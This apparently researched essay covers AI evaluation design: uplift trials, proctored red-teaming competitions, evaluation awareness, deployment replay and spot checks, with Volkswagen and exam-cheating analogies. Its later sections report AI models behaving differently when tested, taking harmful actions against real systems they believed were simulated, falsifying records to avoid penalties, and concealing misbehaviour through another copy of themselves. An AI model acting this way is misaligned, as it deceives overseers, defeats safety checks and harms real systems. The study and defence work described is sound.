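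A baseline can mislead even when everyone is honest. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of biology questions with an expert baseline. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The novices had ample time, which may explain part of their advantage.

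A few of the novices also found questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early. On the other, where the novices could find few of the questions, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. They trusted the novices to comply because most of those doing the written tasks were staff working in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for high scores. Not offering bonuses is easier than watching everyone, but it also removes a reason to try hard.

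Checking credentials takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 people registered, and staff manually checked each one's education and experience. In most subject areas, volunteers needed at least one relevant course but could not have finished a degree. The study had 527 usable participants, about a quarter of those who registered.

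### A supervised trial in the laboratory

The strictest public trial of AI assistance took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus.

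Active Site gave participants laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools for the control group on the devices and the network. It also blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post in them. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Couriers mixed the groups' samples together, so staff assessed them without knowing who had used AI.

Even these controls had a gap, because participants went home after each session. The rules banned studying the tasks outside the laboratory, but Active Site could not enforce this. In an exit survey, four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI to study. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

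The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing success by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

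Active Site had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with no benefit.

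Supervision made it unlikely that hidden AI use in the control group explained the result, but it could not make up for the small number of successes. It was also expensive. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it ran.

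*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later examined the participants' recorded chats and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, but only 12 then completed it, which suggested that the others lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could work. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 / 29 ≈ 41%, instead of 12 / 56 ≈ 21%.

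The AI models in the trial often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. If Active Site had recorded only who passed and who failed, nobody could have discovered this from its data.

Other studies have found larger effects, but they measured different things. In the looser trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The trial took place entirely on computers, and the researchers could not rule out secret AI use in the control group. But such use would normally have narrowed the gap, so it can't explain its size.

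Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's estimate that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but AISI also says its internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so the Active Site result should not reassure anyone much.

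### How proctored red-teaming works

Red-teamers can work under similar controls. The following procedure combines measures from several exercises:

1. **Check who is taking part.** Staff verify each person's identity and qualifications and allow one account per person.
2. **Issue the machines.** The testers use computers that can reach only the target models and approved tools. If they may use other AI models to help, everyone gets the same ones.
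3. **Agree the rules.** Before a 2026 exercise in Singapore, organisers trained the testers, explained how far they could use AI tools, and banned them from working together or overloading the systems.
4. **Fix the tasks and the time.** Everyone attacks the same targets for the same number of hours.
5. **Record the session.** The computers log every message and reply, so that staff can see who found each failure and repeat it.
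6. **Use independent judges.** The judges should not know who produced a result or under what conditions.

In the Amazon study, at least two technical experts and two operational experts judged each plan without knowing whether AI had helped. If their scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert reviewed the plan. Simple tasks need less judging. Singapore set capture-the-flag tasks on AI applications, so a computer could check the answers. Each person had a different hidden string to find, which made copying someone else's answer useless.

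Supervision also helps keep dangerous findings secret, because testers can leave their notes and machines behind. This is worth the trouble if one attack works against many models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. But a tester can still remember an attack and repeat it at home, so organisers also need confidentiality agreements and a quick way to tell developers what to fix.

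### Invited sessions and open competitions

In-person testing isn't always closely supervised. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, thousands of people tested AI models over two and a half days in 2023. KQED described participants streaming in and out and choosing challenges from a points board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* counts 17,469 conversations, about eight per person. This was a good way to involve the public, but most people had little time to develop a difficult attack.

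The Singapore exercise, in January 2026, was smaller and more controlled. Institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 testers, according to the *Challenge Report* (2026) by IMDA, the government agency that organised the exercise. Each tester had three hours to attempt seven challenges in English and the same seven in another language. Everyone solved at least one in each language, but only six people solved all 14.

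The company Gray Swan runs open competitions online. In one in spring 2025, participants had about a month to attack 22 models. A later one, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), had 13 models and two main waves over two weeks. The table compares the four events:

| Event | People | Time available | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 (in person) | 2,244 | 2.5 days | 17,469 conversations | — |
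| Singapore 2026 (in person, by invitation) | Over 80 | 3 hours | Up to 14 challenges each | At least 160 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 (online) | — | About a month | 1.8 million | 62,000 |
| Gray Swan, later competition (online) | 464 | 2 weeks | 271,588 chats | 8,648 |

The figure for Singapore is the minimum if each of 80 people solved two challenges. The counts show that an open competition allows many more attempts, but not which format finds flaws faster, because Singapore's applications ran on two fairly small open models while Gray Swan's competitions tested leading ones. Participants in the later Gray Swan competition averaged 585 chats each and found at least one successful attack on every model.

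Open competitions can also be cheap. Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 in prizes for the spring event, which works out at:

$171,800 / 62,000 ≈ $2.77 per success

This leaves out staff, computing and the unpaid time of people who won nothing. Many of the successes may also be variations on the same attack. In the later competition, the researchers removed exact duplicates, but their method would have missed a copy with one word changed. Singapore gave only token prizes, but bringing more than 80 people together from 14 countries must have cost far more per hour of testing.

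The supervised format is better for comparisons. In Singapore, the same people attacked the same seven challenges in two languages on the same day. Three of the four types of attack had a higher success rate in the regional languages than in English. In an open competition, a model's result may depend on who chose to attack it and when. Gray Swan hid the models' names, which helps, but OpenAI's o3 joined the spring event late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have raised its failure rate, perhaps because participants had already refined their attacks on other models.

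Open registration brings in more people, but many of them do little. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day online contest in which 217 of the 504 people who registered took an active part. About 98% of the active players completed the introductory task and 34% completed the final one. Invitations can avoid this problem, but they favour people who can travel and whom the organisers already know. Organisers can partly correct for that, as Singapore did by inviting linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists, and as DEF CON's organisers did by flying in 220 students.

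### What a clean session is worth

A supervised session that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that one in every 1,000 attempts to break a model would succeed, and that 30 testers make 20 attempts each in an afternoon. The chance that all 600 attempts fail is:

0.999^600 ≈ 55%

If the organisers had thought it equally likely that the model had this weakness or had none, a clean session should lower their estimate of the weakness from 50% only to:

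0.55 / (0.55 + 1) ≈ 35%

Gray Swan's later competition produced an average of about 21,000 chats per model. At a success rate of about 1 in 1,000, that many attempts would lead to about 21 successes.

The calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which overstates how much a short session can find. Attackers learn from their failures, but testers who have to stop after three hours can't use what they have just learned. If a flaw takes ten hours to find, adding more testers to a three-hour session may not help. A determined outsider can spend weeks on one model, use any tools and ask other people for help.

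An open competition without a successful attack would be stronger evidence, but people with a valuable attack may prefer to sell it or keep it for themselves. Some tests, such as those involving weapons, are also too sensitive to open to the public. For these, organisers can run longer supervised sessions, bring the same testers back after they have had time to think, and let them use the tools a real attacker would have.

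Organisers can also use an open contest to choose the people they supervise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online exercise open to any adult living in the US. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers chose testers for a supervised in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. An open contest reaches talented people whom nobody would have thought to invite, and the supervised event would give the organisers a chance to notice if someone had cheated online.

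## Does a controlled setting change the behaviour it is meant to measure?

LSAC and ACCA returned to controlled rooms because they did not trust tests taken elsewhere. Car regulators, by contrast, added tests on the open road because cars were behaving differently in the laboratory.

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. Yacobucci (2015), of the US Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

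Volkswagen's software could easily detect when a car was being tested. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice of violation, which lists the clues as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers can run for a long time without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

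The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to use diesel cars sold in the US to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), of West Virginia University, tested three such cars for the ICCT with portable equipment on a variety of routes. They were not looking for fraud, but their tests exposed the gap. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) gives the results for the two Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much.

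The measurements took more than two years to lead to an admission. The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), places the tests between March and May 2013 and the final report on 15 May 2014. Volkswagen's engineers admitted using the software on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued its notice 15 days later.

Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests. One car's results varied more than twofold and the other's fourfold. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) quotes Carder as saying that performance changes with load, speed and air temperature. Carder also said that an absolute comparison with the laboratory was impossible because the US had no standard for testing cars on the road. These limitations hardly mattered for the Volkswagens, since even the lowest result was five times the limit, but a test this variable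 could easily miss a car that was 10% over.

The EU had started work on road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014), which analyses more than 140 hours of driving over 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, mentions a European Commission working group that was preparing to add road tests to the approval process. From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, which gave manufacturers time to adapt and allowed for the lower precision of portable equipment.

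The EU kept the laboratory test because a fixed procedure is the best way to compare two cars. But the more fixed a procedure is, the easier it is to recognise. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, but a model can recognise them without being programmed to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied two models at several stages of training and found that the models' internal activity already distinguished test questions from real conversations before their developers had trained them to act as assistants.

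### How well models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this ability systematically. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. These scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5.

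Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its older ones. The 0.89 is not directly comparable with Needham and colleagues' 0.83, because scores depend on the transcripts and the wording of the question. For example, every model tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more real than those written by others.

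Some models may recognise a test only by its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell tests from real requests. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used questions whose format no longer gave away their purpose, with some real requests that looked like exam questions and some test questions that looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost the same as guessing, because it had been relying on superficial features of the format.

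All these experiments asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they measure whether a model can recognise a test, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models questions from an honesty test, and at most 6.1% of each model's responses contained any sign that it thought it was being tested. But this rate can rise during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that an early version of o3 mentioned being in a safety test in 2% of its responses to such tests, and in 20.6% after more training, none of which used safety tests.

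Models also mistake real use for a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2, when asked, classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests.

### Does a model that recognises a test act differently?

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. To find out whether recognising a test changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model believes it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

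Several experiments have found that a controlled setting changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and fell when they added it. This is the Volkswagen pattern, in which the test makes behaviour look better than it is.

The effect also depends on what kind of test the model thinks it faces. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the open model Qwen3-32B's written reasoning about risky requests. When the reasoning treated a request as a test of ability, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of safety. To test whether this belief caused the difference, the researchers inserted statements about the type of test into the model's reasoning, and 10 of 11 moved compliance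 in the expected direction.

Nayan and colleagues changed the description of the situation instead. They gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell by a similar amount whether the introduction said that a grader would assess the response (to 13.2%) or described the situation as real (to 12.2%). In one model, Qwen2-7B, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points.

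Not every study has found an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test. Nayan and colleagues found only one significant correlation among the 15 they tested between their measures of test awareness, but it was strong (−0.79). Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to investigate a model's test results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

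A model may behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, and a gap of 7 points remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Because these models were trained to behave this way, the experiment can't show how often the problem arises naturally, but it does show that a tester can't rule it out by reading the model's reasoning.

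Heidari and colleagues describe an outside tester who declined to assess a leading model's safety at all, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

### Models that thought the real world was a simulation

A test can also make behaviour worse. In the tests where Irregular's sandboxes were mistakenly open to the internet, Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of what the four models involved seemed to believe while acting against real systems.

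The models appeared to hold different beliefs about the systems they reached. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described everything it reached as simulated. An internal research model decided that it had found a replica of the whole internet, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption.

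In July, Anthropic accepted such statements as an explanation of what went wrong. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said. Its experiments with Mythos 5 show why. When Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that judgement only about 1% of the time. The Next Web describes the model as acting "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

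Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 mentioned that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed what the model did. It abandoned its original plan only when the evidence included a plain statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

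The belief mattered much more for the internal research model. Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had stopped, with different changes, and counted how often it stopped again within ten steps:

| Change | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A made-up company name in place of the real one | 0% |
| A statement in the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated | 0% |
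| A neutral statement in the model's reasoning | 14% |
| A statement in the model's reasoning that the situation was real | 100% |

The 5.5% suggests that the model's decision to stop during the incident was partly luck. The difference between 0% and 100% is strong evidence that the model would do things in a simulation that it would not knowingly do to a real company.

Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than realism did. The model acted against its target in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not allowed reduced the rate to 23%, and a stronger instruction reduced it to zero. A tester who considers only whether the setting looks real could miss the effect of permission.

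Anthropic also built a new, fully simulated exercise with no permitted solution to see how often the harmful behaviour would recur. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake.

These percentages are poor estimates of behaviour in real use. An AI system was actively trying to provoke the models, and when they concluded that the exercise was simulated, they were right. Suppose that a model does harm only when it thinks a situation is fake. Its rate of harm is then:

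P(harm) = P(thinks it is fake) × P(harm | thinks it is fake)

A model might do harm only when it believes its situation isn't real. If it believes this in 80% of test runs and does harm in half of those, the measured rate of harm will be 40%. If it wrongly believes this in 5% of real situations, and again does harm in half of them, the real rate will be 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. The test would overstate the rate sixteenfold, but the model would still be dangerous.

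Volkswagen's cars did better in the test than on the road, whereas this invented model does worse in the test. A tester who doesn't know which kind of system they are testing can't correct the score by adding a standard margin.

Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the mistake. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure whether it is in one may tend to assume that it is. Mythos 5's explanations also led one of Anthropic's AI monitors to conclude that nothing was real, so the monitor would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about half.

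### When a newer model shows fewer faults

If the next model behaves much better in tests, its developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at hiding it.

METR raised this possibility after it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, partly because OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

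The simpler explanation is that training worked, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same starting point and gave one more exercises in accepting limits, such as impossible tasks in which the right response was to stop. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released version about 4.1. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely before the incidents, so developers probably had not trained the models to do well on this measure. However, the score relies partly on the models' written reasoning, so a model could also improve its score by hiding its reasons.

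In one OpenAI test, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Before safety training, the model did so in 95.2% of runs, and its reasoning discussed grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released model, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI says that the model may have learned to act well for good reasons or may have learned not to mention oversight, and that the company is working on ways to tell the difference.

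To find out whether a test changes a model's behaviour, testers can remove the model's belief that it is being tested and see whether its good behaviour survives. If training has worked, removing the belief should make little difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it would with real users. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers rarely have. METR says that testers can't settle the question in an ordinary test before release because they would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. Strong adjustments can also damage a model, and one model studied by Heidari and colleagues sometimes returned empty responses.

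### More realistic tests

Making a test look more like real work, with untidy files, ordinary requests and no mention of scoring, should help with models that recognise tests by their format. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A convincing set of company emails won't help much if no real company would give the task to an AI system.

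Dangerous situations are especially hard to make plausible. Few real users leave a model alone with an obvious chance to do serious harm and no way to finish its task honestly. A model may also recognise an AI system's writing style, and in Anthropic's simulated exercise an AI system wrote the messages from supposed people.

Some improvements don't require more realism. Anthropic filled one gap by adding cases that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution, a combination its earlier tests had never included. Testers can also give the model an honest way to end the task. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, the model stopped in every replay from the point where its target disappeared. A test may partly measure how a model behaves when it has no such option, which is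 useful to know but different from its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid inventing a situation by using one that has already happened. OpenAI does this before it releases a model, in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and remove information that identifies the user.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
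3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the replay method on about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. It classified nearly all the examples from traditional tests as tests. For this model, replaying real conversations seems to have removed most of the clues that it was being tested.

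The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When the rate of a problem changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. However, for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 for a fault in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

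Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real service, which engineers can reduce. Changes in what users do are harder to deal with. People may give a more capable model new kinds of work, and old conversations won't show how it handles that work.

The method is also weak on rare disasters. Suppose that a failure occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance that it appears at all in a sample of one million is:

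1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

Testers therefore still need red-teaming and artificial tests to look for rare but serious failures.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions can change real files and systems. OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions from its own employees, using another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. It measured realism by how often a replayed session passed for the real one, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Giving the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code and examples of real responses raised that rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. This is a promising way to combine realistic work with isolation, although the imitation can still go wrong when an agent tries something that did not happen in the original session.

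Privacy limits both what a developer can replay and who can check the results. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Automatically removing names and account details may still leave personal information behind, because a detailed description of someone's illness or job can identify them without a name. Sharing the conversations with outside testers would increase the risk of exposing someone.

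Outsiders can use public data instead of a developer's own. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores this option using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to spot a large problem, but a developer might train on WildChat, and its models would then have seen the conversations before.

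### Unannounced checks

Anti-doping officials have long dealt with athletes who behave differently when they expect a test. An athlete who knows the date can stop taking a drug in time for the traces to disappear, so officials also test outside competitions and without warning. Top athletes must say where they will be for one hour of every day, and three missed tests or failures to provide this information within 12 months can lead to a ban.

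A regulator could check AI developers in a similar way. Its staff could open ordinary accounts at random times and repeat some of the tests run on a model before its release. This would show whether the public was using the same model, with the same safeguards, as the developer had submitted. The check would work only if the testers' accounts could not be identified. Otherwise, the developer could treat them differently, as Volkswagen's software did with cars on rollers.

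A model may still recognise the questions in a check that its developer did not expect. An athlete facing an unannounced drug test cannot change what is already in their blood, but a model that recognises a check as it begins can behave well until the check ends. An unannounced check on a model therefore has to look like ordinary work from start to finish.

Records of a model's past work are closer to a blood sample, because the model can't change what it did after a check begins. Investigators can also re-examine old records when their methods improve, as anti-doping laboratories do with stored samples. Anthropic found the January incident with the early Opus 4.6 this way in August. But in Anthropic's wider search, Claude had to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Few organisations could afford a search that large, and searching records finds harm only after it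 has happened.

If a model treats every conversation as one that somebody might check, it may behave well in all of them. OpenAI warns that this good behaviour could disappear wherever the model concludes that nobody is keeping records, such as when it works for a customer that strictly limits data storage. Those conversations are also the hardest to replay or inspect, because the customer asked to keep them private.

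## Is it better to supervise every evaluation or only a sample?

Supervising a sample of tests can deter people and companies from cheating, and it will usually reveal a common fault. It is a poor way to find a rare one, however serious. Employers have long used a compromise in hiring, where everyone takes a test at home and those who do well enough to advance take a second one under supervision. This verification test can be short, because it only has to show whether the first score was believable.

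### A short retest for those who advance

The US military lets applicants take an unsupervised version of its entrance test, the ASVAB, at home. This version is called the PiCAT. According to the official ASVAB website, applicants whose scores suggest they may be eligible must take a supervised verification test within 45 days. The verification test takes 25 to 30 minutes and gives them no new score. If they pass, the home score becomes official. Under the plan the U.S. Air Force described in advance, applicants who failed the verification test would take a full-length supervised test rather than be rejected.

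The International Test Commission has long recommended verification tests. In *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022), the Commission and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) advise testers to give one under secure conditions whenever the first test was not secure. They also advise telling candidates about the detection measures and penalties, offering an appeal, and looking for other evidence before acting on a suspicious result. In July 2025, the ATP announced an update with new guidance on generative AI.

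Aguado, Vidal and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications*, studied a Spanish company that tested job applicants' English grammar. In 2012 and 2013, 3,486 applicants answered 30 questions at home. The 954 who advanced answered ten more under supervision, and the 132 whose scores had fallen suspiciously answered another 20. Compared with giving everyone the full test in a supervised room, the share of answers that the company had to supervise was:

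(954 × 10 + 132 × 20) / (3,486 × 30) ≈ 12%

Only about a quarter of the applicants had to take a supervised test. Even so, verification tests were unusual. Aguado and colleagues cite a 2015 global survey in which 18.3% of respondents used them to protect unsupervised tests, while 40% relied on warnings about cheating.

Home testing may also attract more applicants. Landers and Sackett argued in 2012 that a larger pool can make up for the losses from cheating, because the employer can be more selective. But higher cut-offs can exclude more people from minority groups, according to a British Psychological Society review of their paper.

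### How large a fall is suspicious?

Few people get exactly the same score twice, so a tester has to decide how large a fall is too large to be luck. Lord (1974), in *A Statistical Test for Cheating*, worked this out for someone who had taken three versions of the same exam. Aguado and colleagues used a later formula by Guo and Drasgow:

Z = (U − V) / √(SE_U² + SE_V²)

U is the candidate's estimated ability from the unsupervised test, and V is the estimate from the verification test. SE_U and SE_V are their standard errors, which measure how imprecise the estimates are. Aguado and colleagues flagged anyone with a Z above 2.32, which about 1% of honest candidates should exceed. They also capped very large standard errors, because these would otherwise have hidden many cheats.

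In their simulations, a fairly able candidate had standard errors of about 0.18 at home and 0.37 on the short retest. To count as suspicious, the fall therefore had to exceed:

2.32 × √(0.18² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.95

One unit on this scale is roughly a standard deviation of ability. The method caught 54–60% of simulated cheaters of average or higher ability who had gained one unit, but only 13–19% of weaker ones. It caught 71–88% of those who had gained three units. Most of the imprecision comes from the retest, so lengthening it would help more than lengthening the home test.

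A better formula for detecting cheating also helps a little. *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests* (Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues, 2020) compared five formulas using 91,000 simulated candidates. The best was designed for short tests, and four of the five kept false alarms close to 1%. But all five had trouble detecting small gains from cheating.

The Spanish company's retest flagged 132 candidates, or 13.8% of those who took it. Chance alone should have produced about ten flags. The 20 extra questions cleared only five people, but this wasn't an independent check because the final score still included the first ten answers. Flagged candidates also took 5.78 seconds longer per question than their home scores would predict. This fits cheating, but someone who was ill or very nervous might also be slow.

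Other employers have found much less cheating. *Dealing with the threats inherent in unproctored Internet testing of cognitive ability* (Lievens and Burke, 2011) reported negligible falls in scores in a large hiring programme that used verification tests. The Spanish candidates did not know when they took the home test that they might be retested, which may be why so many seem to have cheated. All this evidence predates chatbots, so cheating could be much more common now.

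### Honest candidates whose scores fall

An employer who invites only the highest scorers will tend to pick people who were lucky as well as able. Their luck won't usually repeat, so their scores will fall on average even if nobody cheated. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 1 and the home test a standard error of 0.5. Candidates who score 2 units above average will have a true ability of about:

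2 × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 1.6

They should score about 0.4 lower on the retest. With a standard error of 0.18, they would be expected to score only about 0.06 lower, so a precise home test largely avoids the problem.

Honest candidates can also score lower because of illness, a late train or a noisy room. The standard errors in the formula allow for luck with the questions, but not for these effects. Suppose that such effects make a person's performance vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3. A fall of 0.95 is then much less unusual, and the method wrongly flags about 5% of honest candidates instead of about 1%. Among 800 honest candidates, that would mean about 40 false flags instead of eight.

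Practice can raise a person's score on a second test, which can hide some of the cheating on the first. Glaze (2009) compared people's scores on an unsupervised test with their scores when they retook it for research, and found that the changes fitted a practice effect better than cheating.

A large fall is therefore a good reason to give a longer test but a weak reason to reject someone. Aguado and colleagues likewise warn that the evidence from their method may not be strong enough to reject a candidate.

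### When do spot checks deter cheating?

A tester may be able to prevent cheating without checking everyone. Cheating does not pay, on average, if:

q × d × L > G

Here, q is the chance of a check, d the chance that a check detects the cheating, L the penalty and G the gain. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and 80% detection, the tester must check more than:

1 / (0.8 × 10) = 12.5%

L includes the loss of whatever the cheat had gained. Sending a candidate who fails a verification test to a full supervised test takes away that gain but adds no further penalty, so L is 1. With 80% detection, the expected loss is then only 0.8 of the gain, even if the employer checks everyone, and a candidate who doesn't mind cheating still has reason to try. A ban would deter them, but it would also hurt honest candidates who failed the check because they had a bad day.

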